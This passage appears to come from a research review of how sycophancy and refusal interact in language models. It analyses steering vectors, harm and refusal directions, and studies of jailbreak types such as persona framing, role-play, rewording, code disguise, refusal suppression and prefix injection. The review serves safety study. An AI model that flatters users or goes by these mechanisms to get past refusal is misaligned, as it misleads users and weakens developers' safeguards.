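The differences between kinds of sycophancy still matter, because a general sycophancy vector combines the side effects of its parts. If a is the agreement part, p the praise part and r the refusal direction, the vector changes the refusal component by

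(a + p)·r = a·r + p·r

Suppose a·r = −3 and p·r = 0. Adding the general vector then lowers the refusal component by 3, while adding the praise part alone leaves it unchanged. A developer who wanted only to reduce flattery could therefore avoid changing refusal by steering with the praise part alone. If instead a·r = −3 and p·r = 3, the two effects cancel, and a test of the general vector would miss that each part changes the refusal component.

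Some kinds of sycophancy may be more closely linked to refusal than others. Buchan suggests that a vector that makes a model disagree might partly activate refusal, but did not test this. Rejecting a claim and refusing a request can also involve similar words. The direction that Pandey found in Gemma promotes words such as "none" and "nothing" at one end and "yes" and "agreed" at the other. Praise has no such obvious connection with saying no. Giving in after an objection might be linked more to refusal under repeated pressure than to direct refusal.

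Most ready-made sycophancy vectors cannot distinguish these cases. Panickssery et al. and Kelkar et al. built theirs from multiple-choice questions in which the user states an opinion, so any effect of these vectors on refusal is mainly evidence about how refusal relates to agreeing with the user's opinions.

Even a close similarity between two kinds of sycophancy does not guarantee the same effect on refusal. If two vectors have a cosine of c with each other, and one has a cosine of s with the refusal direction, the other's cosine with refusal can lie anywhere in the range

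cs ± √((1 − c²)(1 − s²))

The factual and opinion sycophancy vectors in Gemma 3 have a cosine similarity of 0.84. If the factual vector had a cosine of −0.3 with the refusal vector, the opinion vector's cosine with refusal could be anything from about −0.77 to 0.27. Steering with the opinion vector could therefore weaken refusal much more than steering with the factual vector does, or it could strengthen refusal. To find out, researchers would have to steer each kind of sycophancy separately and count the refusals.

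## Whether jailbreaks work by switching off refusal

A jailbreak could get past refusal in at least two ways. It could leave the model's recognition of harm intact but stop that recognition from producing a refusal. Or it could change what the model takes the request to be, so that the model sees little harm in it. A simple formula shows the difference:

refusal signal = harm signal × connection

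Suppose a model's refusal signal equals its harm signal multiplied by the strength of the connection between them, and the model refuses when the refusal signal exceeds 4. A plain harmful request with a harm signal of 8 and a connection strength of 1 produces a refusal signal of 8, so the model refuses. A jailbreak that weakens the connection to 0.25 lowers the refusal signal to 2. A jailbreak that disguises the request and lowers its harm signal to 2 has the same result. The model answers in both cases, and a tester who sees only the answers cannot tell which change caused them.

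If a sycophantic eagerness to please weakens the connection, then a less eager model should be harder to jailbreak in the first way, because restoring the connection to 1 brings the refusal signal back to 8. But it would be no better at refusing the disguised request, because the connection there was already 1.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

The first account requires models to represent harm separately from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Chat software adds a few tokens after the user's message to mark where it ends and the answer begins. The researchers read activations at the last token of the user's message and at the last of these added tokens.

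Zhao and colleagues used the models' mistakes to find out what each position encodes. Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, but they sometimes do the reverse. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but its activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for harmless requests it had answered. Refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore group by harm at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the prompt.

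Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so to tell the two apart, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". With a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". With a harmful request, either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

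This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction doesn't simply promote words of refusal, since it made the model say the opposite. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement. If that direction promotes "No" whatever the question, as its effect on harmful requests suggests, the answer would have stayed "No" even if the judgement had changed. In an online discussion of their work, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the direction may elicit words of refusal rather than a decision to decline. They added that, without the two fixed answers, a steered model might ignore the question and refuse.

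They also report that harmfulness directions differ between kinds of harm, while refusal directions are more alike. This fits the idea that a model can have several reasons for refusing but makes a single decision. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests changed that decision but left their harm signal largely unchanged.

*HARC* reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B were closely aligned around layer 12 but nearly perpendicular in late layers. Both directions came from the same harmful and harmless requests and differed only in the token at which the researchers read the activations, so the late-layer difference could reflect position in the prompt rather than meaning. To check, the researchers computed a second pair of directions from the model's answers. In late layers, each direction aligned with its counterpart in the other pair, while harmfulness and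 refusal remained nearly perpendicular, a pattern that position alone would not produce.

### Which jailbreaks affect which signal

Zhao and colleagues also measured both signals in jailbreak prompts that used persuasion, fixed templates or adversarial suffixes (strings of text optimised by an algorithm). The refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal remained strong for some prompts. The evidence is clearest for persuasion, where a detector based on Qwen2's own harm signal correctly classified 75% of the prompts that had got past the model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, Meta's separate harm detector. So Qwen2 still represented most of these requests as harmful, even though it answered them.

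*HARC* gives a clearer breakdown by type, using one attack method for each. The table shows the signals in Llama 3.1 8B before the model began to answer.

| Type of jailbreak | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewording of the request | Suppressed | Active |
| Disguise as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Persona framing fits the first account, and disguising a request as code fits the second. Rewording fits neither, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. An active signal evidently does not guarantee a refusal. This case also conflicts with one of the paper's summary claims, that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt.

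The harm signal returned as the model wrote its answer, strongly when the request had been reworded or framed with a persona, and more weakly when it had been disguised as code. The paper interprets this as the model recognising the harm too late to change its response. But the signal may show only that the answer contained harmful text, which a model could detect without having recognised the request as harmful.

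If jailbreaks exploit a gap between the two signals, closing the gap should make models harder to jailbreak. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B so that harmful requests activated both signals together, in the prompt and in the answer. The average attack success rate fell by more than three quarters in both models, and neither model refused harmless requests more often. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which could account for some of the improvement.

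### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

If different types of jailbreak affect different signals, an intervention that stops one type might not stop another. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested this with 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they measured how it shifts the model's activations by taking the difference between the mean activations for the same requests with and without the jailbreak. The result is a jailbreak vector.

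They then subtracted each vector while the model processed jailbreaks of the same type and of other types. They used only jailbreaks that had already succeeded, so the attack success rate without steering was 100%. The table shows the average rate with steering. For the third column, the researchers first removed each jailbreak vector's component along a harmfulness direction.

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Without harm component | Random vector |
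|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

A vector derived from one type of jailbreak also countered other types. Even the vector from unreadable adversarial suffixes stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary language. The vectors were similar to one another, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model. Two comparison vectors, one for happiness and one for a translation into Italian that did not work as a jailbreak, were much less similar to them. The method also worked on Llama 2 and Llama 3, though most jailbreaks failed on these models, leaving only a few dozen successful examples to test.

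Ball and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks share an internal mechanism. But one vector could stop them all even if their mechanisms differed. In the example at the start of this section, a weakened connection and a disguised request both gave a refusal signal of 2. Adding 3 would raise the signal to 5 and restore refusal in both cases. If jailbreak vectors point mainly away from refusal, subtracting them would restore refusal however the attack worked.

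The third column of the table gives better evidence of a common element. Removing the harm component made the vectors much less effective in three of the four models. In Vicuna 13B, that component accounts for roughly (48 − 2)/(66 − 2), or 72%, of the vector's advantage over a random one. The share is about half in Qwen and only 3% in MPT. Lowering the harm signal therefore seems to be a large part, but not all, of what many jailbreaks have in common.

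How much a jailbreak lowered the harm signal also did not predict how often it worked. The jailbreaks that lowered it most were not the most successful, and in Qwen a persona jailbreak lowered it relatively little but worked on 96% of the requests. Persona framing also left the harm signal active in HARC's test.

These results are harder to interpret for two reasons. First, subtracting jailbreak vectors lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by 16 percentage points, so some of its apparent robustness may have come from damage to the model. Second, the researchers measured the harm signal at the end of the instruction, where the activation may already reflect refusal. When they instead used a harmfulness direction averaged over the whole instruction, the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT. This could explain part of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues, who found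 that the harm signal often survives.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found less in common between jailbreaks. They trained probes on the activations from 35 attack methods to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes were at least 70% accurate on types seen in training, and over 80% in three of the five models. On types left out of training, the average was typically below 70%, and accuracy was often worse than guessing. This is compatible with the steering results, because one intervention can stop many types of jailbreak even if each type succeeds through different features.

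### Role-play and the start of the answer

Role-play jailbreaks state the harmful request openly, so they are a useful test of whether a model still recognises the request as harmful. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in the same form, then placed both inside four role-play framings. Across four models and two sets of requests, the framings reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from 41–99% to 0–10%.

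The researchers measured how much of the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests remained:

share retained = (d·r) ÷ (r·r)

Here r is the average activation for plain harmful requests minus the average for plain harmless ones, and d is the same difference inside the role-play. If r = (4, 0) and d = (3, 2), the share is 12/16 = 0.75. If d = (0.4, 1), the share is 1.6/16 = 0.1.

These two examples are close to the actual results in the late layers of three models. For requests that a model refused in plain form but not in role-play, the share was 0.75 to 0.80 at the tokens of the request and 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation, because information about harm seems to be present but have little influence where the answer begins.

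Some of the information at the request was bound to survive, because a model reads its prompt in order and only the role-play text before the request could alter the activations there. The difference also shrank a great deal when the model still refused, to a share of 0.26 to 0.30 at the start of the answer, so the measure is associated with refusal but is far from a complete explanation. In Llama and Qwen, the plain prompts included a standard system message that the role-play prompts lacked. This probably did not cause the pattern, because Gemma showed it too and had no system message in either case.

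To test whether the loss at the start of the answer affects behaviour, the researchers added back what was missing there:

repair = r − d

In selected settings, the models then refused 100% of the requests that they had answered in role-play. Conversely, removing the component along r from plain harmful requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. These are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, measured on the same requests used to compute the vectors, so repair would probably work less well on new requests. Restored refusal also does not prove that the repair restored information about harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied attacks that supply the opening of the model's answer, and restored refusal to 100% even by inserting an average activation from harmless requests.

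In a further experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues built the vectors from one set of requests and tested them on another. They divided each role-play into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and measured how much each part increased harmful answers. The scenario and closing instructions had a larger effect together than alone, and adding a persona to both raised the rate of harmful answers by another 12.4 percentage points. They then steered the models to reverse the average change in activations that a given part caused at the start of the answer.

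In prompts without a persona, reversing the effect of the scenario reduced harmful answers by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. But it also raised refusal of the harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Steering would do this if it raised the refusal signal directly. In the earlier example, a harmless request with a harm signal of 2 and a connection of 1 has a refusal signal of 2, and adding 3 to that signal makes the model refuse the request. Restoring the connection between harm and refusal would not make the model refuse it.

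However, the models already handled the harmless requests badly before steering. In one role-play framing, 82% of Gemma's answers were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and only 9% were useful. With steering at one layer, Gemma refused all of these requests, but 43% of its answers were useful because many refusals included safe help. In another framing, Llama answered 31% of the harmless requests with harmful content before steering, so some of its additional refusals may have been appropriate.

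In Llama, the parts of the role-play also acted through different components. When the researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads in one layer with those from a prompt without the scenario, harmful answers fell by 56.2 points. For the closing instructions, a similar replacement in the MLP of an earlier layer produced the largest reduction, 33.3 points. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have the same effect as replacing those of the selected heads. The researchers had fixed their choices before this final test, but it was not fully independent, because at least 230 of its 258 requests had appeared in earlier analyses. Still, if the parts of a single jailbreak can act through different components, it would be surprising if all jailbreaks acted through only one.

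### Steering against over-refusal

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Developers want to reduce this over-refusal without making the model answer harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé III tried five steering methods on four models. As mentioned earlier, steering barely affected Llama 3.1 8B's safety on plain harmful requests but halved it under jailbreaks. This result was part of a wider pattern. The table gives the safety score before steering, where 1 is best, and the range of changes across the five methods.

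| Model | Plain requests: before | Plain requests: change | Jailbreaks: before | Jailbreaks: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

Every method made every model less safe under jailbreaks, even though the researchers had tried to protect refusal of harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé III explain that four of the methods learned from examples that included refusals of plain harmful requests. The fifth removed the component of its steering vector that lay along the difference between harmful and harmless requests, much as Li and Kasneci removed the refusal direction from theirs. This method still reduced safety under jailbreaks by 0.09 to 0.25.

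The effect on plain requests is small partly because the researchers chose the steering strength that best balanced answering harmless requests with refusing plain harmful ones. This choice did not protect the model against jailbreaks. A developer who tuned a vector in the same way would get a similarly reassuring result on plain requests.

Direct refusal and resistance to jailbreaks are therefore separate in that a model can keep most of one while losing much of the other. They may not have separate controls, though, since the single control with a threshold described earlier could explain most of the table. Gemma is harder to explain this way. With every method, its safety fell under jailbreaks but rose by 0.04 on plain requests, and moving a single control towards compliance should not make a model safer on any request. However, a rise that small could be due to chance.

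Goyal and Daumé III offer an explanation based on Qwen's activations. Harmful requests had activations much closer to those of harmless requests when jailbreak text came before them. A vector that makes the model answer harmless requests more often would then make it answer the jailbroken ones more often too.

This seems to support the idea that jailbreaks disguise harm. However, the researchers took these activations from the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect refusal rather than harm. Jailbroken requests would look harmless at that position even if the model had recognised the harm earlier and the jailbreak had suppressed only the refusal signal. Measuring activations at the tokens of the request itself, using the same prompts, could help distinguish the two explanations.

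On either explanation, a test that uses only plain harmful requests can miss a serious loss of safety. A sycophancy vector could leave direct refusal intact and still make the model much easier to jailbreak, so researchers checking its side effects have to measure both direct refusal and resistance to jailbreaks.

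## Tests that steer one behaviour and measure the others

If refusal and sycophancy share a control, changing either one should change the other. The table lists the behaviour changed in each study and what was then measured. *Steering Externalities* (2026), one of the studies listed, reports that steering towards compliance lowered the refusal rate from 86% to 30% in Llama 3 8B and from 90% to 68% in Gemma 7B.

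| Behaviour changed | Sycophancy | Direct refusal | Refusal under jailbreaks or pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user's opinions, by steering | Target | Li and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
| Praise alone, by steering | Target | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sycophancy, by training | Target | Wang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues; Gautam and colleagues |
| Refusal reduced, by steering | Siu and colleagues | Target | Not tested |
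| Refusal increased, by steering | Not tested | Target | Chowdhury and colleagues |
| Compliance increased, by steering | Not tested | Goyal and Daumé III; *Steering Externalities* | Goyal and Daumé III |
| Jailbreak success reduced, by training | Gautam and colleagues | Not tested | Target |

None of these researchers increased refusal and then measured sycophancy, or steered praise alone and then counted refusals. A full test of double dissociation by steering would require steering sycophancy and refusal one at a time in the same model and measuring both each time, which none of them did.

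### Steering sycophancy and counting successful attacks

Li and colleagues tested six chat models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used the multiple-choice method of Panickssery and colleagues to make vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy. They added each vector at multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 while the model answered 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o mini judged whether the answers were unsafe.

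The models received each request in plain form and under two simple attacks. Refusal suppression forbids the wording models use to refuse, and prefix injection requires the model to begin its answer with a given sentence.

Steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points on plain requests. Under the attacks, steering toward some traits raised the rate by more than 30 points, and the largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50. Adding sycophancy vectors generally raised the rate, and subtracting them had roughly the opposite effect, as the shared-control view predicts.

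In one example, Qwen2.5 14B with strong sycophancy steering still refused a plain request about counterfeiting money, but it answered the same request under both attacks, which it had resisted without steering. Goyal and Daumé III saw the same pattern when they steered against over-refusal. A single control with a threshold could again explain it.

Li and colleagues do not report how much more sycophantic the models became at these settings, so nobody can calculate a selectivity ratio. They checked the models' general knowledge for only three of the nine traits, excluding sycophancy. In those checks, Qwen2.5 7B's score on a standard knowledge test changed by up to 12 points. They did not compare the trait vectors with random vectors, which can also weaken refusal.

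### How much the refusal direction explains

To find out why some vectors raised attack success and others lowered it, Li and colleagues calculated a slope for each vector:

slope = (attack success rate at m = 1.5 − rate at m = −1.5) ÷ 3

If the rate is 50% at the highest multiplier and 20% at the lowest, the slope is 10 points per unit. They then tested how well a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicted its slope. The table shows the share of the variation in slope between vectors that the cosine accounts for.

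| Model | Plain requests | Refusal suppression | Prefix injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66% | 88% | 2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 94% | 87% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 64% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 88% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 98% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84% | 91% | 88% |

Vectors that pointed further away from refusal raised attack success more, and the sycophancy vectors pointed away from refusal. This pattern failed only for Qwen2.5 3B under prefix injection, where steering changed the attack success rate by just 1.4 points on average, so there was hardly any variation to explain.

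These high percentages are imprecise because each regression uses only nine vectors. In Llama under prefix injection, for example, the correlation of −0.93 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.99 to −0.70, so the true share of variation explained could be anywhere from about 48% to 97%.

The vectors also fell into two groups, one pointing towards refusal and the other away from it. A straight line can fit two well-separated groups closely even if the cosine is unrelated to the side effect within each group. The regressions are good evidence that the sign of the overlap matters, but weaker evidence that a sycophancy vector's cosine predicts the size of its side effect.

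The slopes were steeper in larger models. Under prefix injection, each 0.1 decrease in cosine was associated with an extra 3.7 points of attack success per unit of multiplier in Llama 2 7B and 19.3 points in Qwen2.5 32B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap with the refusal direction. But the change in the refusal component depends on the vector's length as well as its cosine, and the regression leaves length out. Longer vectors would produce steeper slopes even if larger models were no more sensitive.

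Li and colleagues then removed the refusal direction from every vector and steered again. The average change in attack success shrank by only 11% in Qwen2.5 3B, 15% in Gemma, 25% in Llama and about 20% in the other models. In Qwen2.5 14B under prefix injection, for example, it shrank from 20.6 to 17.4 points. If the overlap had caused the changes, most of them should have disappeared.

It may seem contradictory that a component can predict nearly all the differences between vectors and yet account for so little of their effect. But suppose that refusal depends equally on two directions, r and s, and that every vector has four times as much of s as of r:

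| Component along r | Component along s | Change in refusal | Change after removing r |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −8 | −10 | −8 |
| −1 | −4 | −5 | −4 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The component along r predicts the change in refusal perfectly, but removing it reduces every change by only 20%. This would fit the evidence that several directions can control refusal. The average change was also unlikely to fall to zero, because later layers could rebuild part of the refusal component and almost any disturbance might change a few borderline answers.

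On the partial-overlap view, removing the refusal component should shrink the side effect without eliminating it. However, the reductions are averages over all nine traits, and Li and colleagues did not report whether the corrected sycophancy vector still made models sycophantic. If the vector no longer did so, the result would be closer to what a shared control would produce.

### Removing refusal and measuring sycophancy

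In the 2026 version of their benchmark, Siu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer harmful requests, then measured the effect on other behaviours, including sycophancy. They did not steer sycophancy itself.

The researchers tried five steering methods and chose the layer and strength for each on a separate set of prompts. In the standard version of the test, they rejected any setting that changed the model's next-word predictions on harmless instructions too much. With this limit, only two methods clearly suppressed refusal. Both use a direction computed from a difference in mean activations. One removes the component along that direction, and the other resets it to its average value for harmless requests. With these methods, the models answered between 54% and 80% of the harmful prompts used for selection, compared with at most 7% for the other three. In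 Gemma, no setting of the removal method passed the limit, so only the resetting method worked.

The sycophancy test has 110 prompts from DarkBench, a benchmark for manipulative chatbot behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was even slightly dishonest in order to reinforce the user's beliefs, for example by encouraging climate scepticism in someone who mentions reading sceptical articles.

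Suppressing refusal made the models significantly more sycophantic and made them try harder to befriend the user. Other effects varied more between models. Moral judgements and the rejection of toxic statements deteriorated severely in Llama but barely changed in Qwen. The paper reports a deterioration of up to 76% in social behaviours as a group, which also includes favouritism towards the developer's products and claims to human-like qualities, so the figure does not measure sycophancy alone.

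A shared control would explain why removing refusal increases sycophancy, but part of the increase could come from the scoring. A model that declines to discuss a user's belief does not reinforce it, so it passes the sycophancy test. Suppose a model declines 11 of the 110 prompts before steering. If steering makes it answer all 11, and 8 of those answers are sycophantic, its sycophancy rate rises by about 7 points even if its behaviour on the other 99 prompts stays the same. To rule this out, researchers would have to score only the prompts that the model answered both before and after steering.

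Any kind of steering may also disturb sycophancy easily. Whichever behaviour Siu and colleagues steered, social behaviours and moral and political judgements changed most, by more than 10 points on average in Llama and about 5 in the other two models. Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2 points. If steering against bias or factual errors also shifts social behaviours, the shift after removing refusal is weaker evidence of a special link between refusal and those behaviours. The changes were not always in the same direction, since one method for reducing factual errors in Llama improved some social behaviours.

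The measurement is also fairly rough. GPT-4o's agreement with human judges on DarkBench is 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for the model that judged answers to harmful requests. Siu and colleagues therefore treat the DarkBench results as trends rather than precise values. They also cut answers off after 64 tokens, so the judge may have missed a correction that came after a sympathetic opening.

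They did not test increasing refusal, because earlier researchers had found that this makes models refuse everything. The unsteered models also answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, which left little room for improvement. A model that refuses everything would get an excellent sycophancy score without being any more honest, so a test of increased refusal would need a milder intervention that still lets the model converse normally.

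### Steering only some prompts

Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which applies a vector only when a prompt's activations are similar enough to a chosen reference direction. To suppress refusal, for example, the method would steer only on prompts that look harmful.

Conditional steering worked well for refusal. It was as effective as steering without the restriction on next-word predictions, while its side effects were close to those of the more cautious standard setting. It worked less well for bias, because the bias prompts resembled the harmless prompts used to set the threshold, and the program steered when it should not have.

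Conditional steering restricts which prompts are steered, but not which behaviours change. The vector (−3, 4) from the earlier example lowers refusal by 3 and raises agreement by 4. Applying it only to harmful requests would leave a conversation about the user's essay unchanged, but would still change both behaviours on the harmful requests. This could be enough for a developer who mainly cares about ordinary conversation, but it does not test whether the model controls refusal and sycophancy separately.

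### Training with a feature that is later removed

In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal*, Wang and colleagues used training to change sycophancy in three Qwen3.5 base models (2, 9 and 35 billion parameters) and tested the models without steering.

The researchers first had each model write a sycophantic and an independent answer to each of 1,400 prompts, and chose the sparse autoencoder feature whose activity differed most between the two sets. They then steered with this feature to check that it affected behaviour. In the 2B model, adding it turned 88% of the initially independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it turned 57% of the initially sycophantic answers independent.

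They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, adding the sycophancy feature to the activations during training and removing it afterwards. This method is meant to reduce sycophancy. The added feature already makes the model's answers more like the sycophantic examples, so training changes the weights less.

For example, suppose a model's agreeableness is 2 and the sycophantic examples require 10. Ordinary training raises it by 8. If researchers add 5 during training, the model needs to learn an increase of only 3 to reach 10, and once they remove the feature, its agreeableness is 5. If they subtract 5 instead, the model has to learn an increase of 13 and ends up at 15. A real model may compensate only partly. In a simplified calculation, Wang and colleagues give the lasting change as

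lasting change = −β × w ÷ (w + ρ)

where β is the amount added, w is how strongly training fits the examples and ρ is the model's resistance to change. If w and ρ are equal, adding 5 leaves the model 2.5 lower than ordinary training would, at 3.5 instead of 6.

The method therefore limits how much sycophancy a model learns from sycophantic examples, but it doesn't necessarily make the model less sycophantic than it was before training. The results below compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples.

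In the 35B model, adding the feature at a strength of 5 reduced the share of sycophantic answers by 53.5 points, from 86.3% to 32.8%. Direct refusal of harmful requests rose by only 1.7 points, or five more refusals out of 296. Refusal had room to rise further, because the ordinary fine-tuned model refused only 80% of the requests. In the 2B model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and direct refusal by 7.1. The 9B model needed a strength of 40 for a large reduction in sycophancy, and its direct refusal fell slightly.

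Subtracting the feature during training made all three models more sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning did. Direct refusal stayed the same in the 9B model, rose slightly in the 35B model and fell modestly in the 2B model. If the feature tightly linked sycophancy to direct refusal, refusal should have fallen in all three.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training with three random features for each model. They measured how much higher the sycophancy rate was after subtracting a feature than after adding it, averaged over strengths of 1, 2 and 5. The difference for the chosen feature was 36.8 points in the 2B model, 6.5 in the 9B model and 41.0 in the 35B model. The highest figures for random features were 1.2, 0.8 and 15.0 respectively. At these strengths, the chosen feature clearly had a more specific effect on sycophancy than the random ones.

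At higher strengths, random features could reduce sycophancy in the 35B model as much as the chosen feature did. They also increased direct refusal by at least as much. The model's small increase in direct refusal may therefore come from disturbing the training rather than from reducing sycophancy.

Reducing sycophancy did not reliably strengthen direct refusal, which is more surprising because the design favoured a link between the two. One of the seven types of prompt used to find the feature consisted of harmful requests, where the sycophantic answer complied and the independent answer kept to safety boundaries. This type supplied 200 of the 1,400 pairs, so the feature may partly represent compliance with harmful requests. The same type also supplied 57 of the 400 prompts in the sycophancy test.

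### Direct refusal and refusal under pressure

Wang and colleagues next tested whether less sycophantic models would be better at refusing when the user pressed them to comply. They added one of four short texts to each of the same 296 requests. The texts praised the assistant, appealed to its trust, described dependence on it, or expressed disappointment. The table shows refusal rates for the base model, the model after ordinary fine-tuning, and a selected version trained with the sycophancy feature added.

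| Model | Version | Direct refusal | Refusal under pressure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Base | 41.9% | 65.2% | +23.3 |
| 2B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.9% | 57.4% | +15.5 |
| 2B | Feature added | 75.7% | 75.0% | −0.7 |
| 9B | Base | 87.2% | 90.9% | +3.7 |
| 9B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.4% | 65.5% | −12.8 |
| 9B | Feature added | 76.7% | 80.1% | +3.4 |
| 35B | Base | 88.9% | 91.9% | +3.0 |
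| 35B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.4% | 64.2% | −16.2 |
| 35B | Feature added | 85.8% | 90.5% | +4.7 |

Fine-tuning on sycophantic answers weakened refusal under pressure in all three models, by 7.8 to 27.7 points. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, adding the feature during training recovered 17.6 points in the 2B model, 14.5 in the 9B and 26.4 in the 35B.

The two kinds of refusal separated most clearly in the 9B model, where adding the feature raised refusal under pressure by 14.5 points and lowered direct refusal by 1.7. In the 35B model both rose, but refusal under pressure rose almost five times as much. These results are consistent with the partial-overlap view, which predicts a stronger link under social pressure.

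The 2B model does not fit this pattern. Its direct refusal rose by 33.8 points, about twice as much as its refusal under pressure. The selected version used a strength of 10. At a strength of 5, direct refusal fell by 7.1 points. This difference of about 41 points is hard to attribute to sycophancy, which had already dropped by 43 points at the lower strength. The stronger intervention probably affected refusal in some other way.

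It is also doubtful that the added text worked as pressure on every model. All three base models refused more often with it than without it. Sycophantic fine-tuning reversed this effect in the two larger models but not in the 2B model. The texts tell the model not to refuse, and mentioning refusal may have made the request look like one that an assistant would turn down.

Each text combines a social appeal with an explicit demand for a direct answer, so it resembles the refusal-suppression attack that Li and colleagues used. A model that refuses more often when given these texts may be better at resisting flattery and disappointment, or it may just be less willing to follow an instruction not to refuse. Testing the appeal and the demand separately would distinguish these explanations.

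To help rule out a general increase in refusal as the cause, Wang and colleagues looked only at requests that both fine-tuned versions of a model refused in plain form. The 35B model had 235 such requests. Under pressure, the ordinary version gave harmful help with 54 of them where the version trained with the feature did not, and the reverse never happened. The counts were 29 and 2 in the 9B model, and 16 and 1 in the 2B model. A single control with a threshold could still produce these results if the ordinary version refused the plain requests by a narrower margin.

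The choice of training settings makes the size of the recovery less certain. The strengths were 10, 80 and 30 for the three models, much higher than those at which the chosen feature had clearly outperformed random ones. Wang and colleagues report no random-feature control for the pressure test, so the gains may not depend on the sycophancy feature. They also describe the revised settings behind the pressure results as exploratory, and they trained all the models with one random seed.

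The researchers had seen no obvious decline in the 35B model's answers at strengths up to 15, but here the strength was 30. But only 2% of its answers in the sycophancy test were repetitive or unclear, so a collapse in quality is unlikely to explain the recovery. A more convincing test would fix the strengths in advance and train several copies with both the chosen and random features.

After ordinary fine-tuning, direct refusal fell by 8.8 points in the 9B model and 8.4 in the 35B model. Learning sycophancy may have caused these drops, but fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusal, and Wang and colleagues report no control models trained on the ordinary instructions alone.

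### Why the results differ

Li and colleagues found that sycophancy steering affected safety, while Wang and colleagues found little connection between sycophancy and direct refusal. Part of this disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of request. Both groups saw fairly small changes on most plain harmful requests and larger ones when extra text pushed the model to comply. The 2B model is the main exception to this pattern. However, *Steering Externalities* reports a large drop in refusal on plain requests. This may be because a vector aimed directly at compliance has a stronger effect on refusal than a sycophancy vector does.

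A vector's overlap with refusal also has different effects in steering and in training. Steering with (−3, 4) lowers refusal by 3 on every prompt. Suppose researchers instead add (−3, 4) while training a model on sycophantic answers. The examples determine how agreeable the model should be, and the vector already supplies 4 of that agreement, so the model learns 4 less than it otherwise would. But if no example requires a refusal, the model doesn't learn to make up for the missing 3. After the researchers remove the vector, agreement is 4 lower than after ordinary training and refusal is unchanged.

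Training with an added feature could therefore leave direct refusal unchanged even if the feature pointed strongly away from refusal. Wang and colleagues' finding is good evidence that a training method can reduce learned sycophancy without strengthening direct refusal, but it does not show that steering with the same feature would leave refusal unchanged. They could test this by adding the feature to a finished model while it answers the 296 harmful requests.

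The studies also used different kinds of models. Li and colleagues and Siu and colleagues used chat models, which developers have trained to refuse, and that training partly determines how their activations represent refusal. Wang and colleagues used base models, although the two larger ones already refused nearly 90% of plain harmful requests. Refusal in the base models may depend less on a single direction than it does in chat models, or it may depend on a different direction. If so, changing sycophancy might affect refusal in a chat model but not in a base model of the same size.

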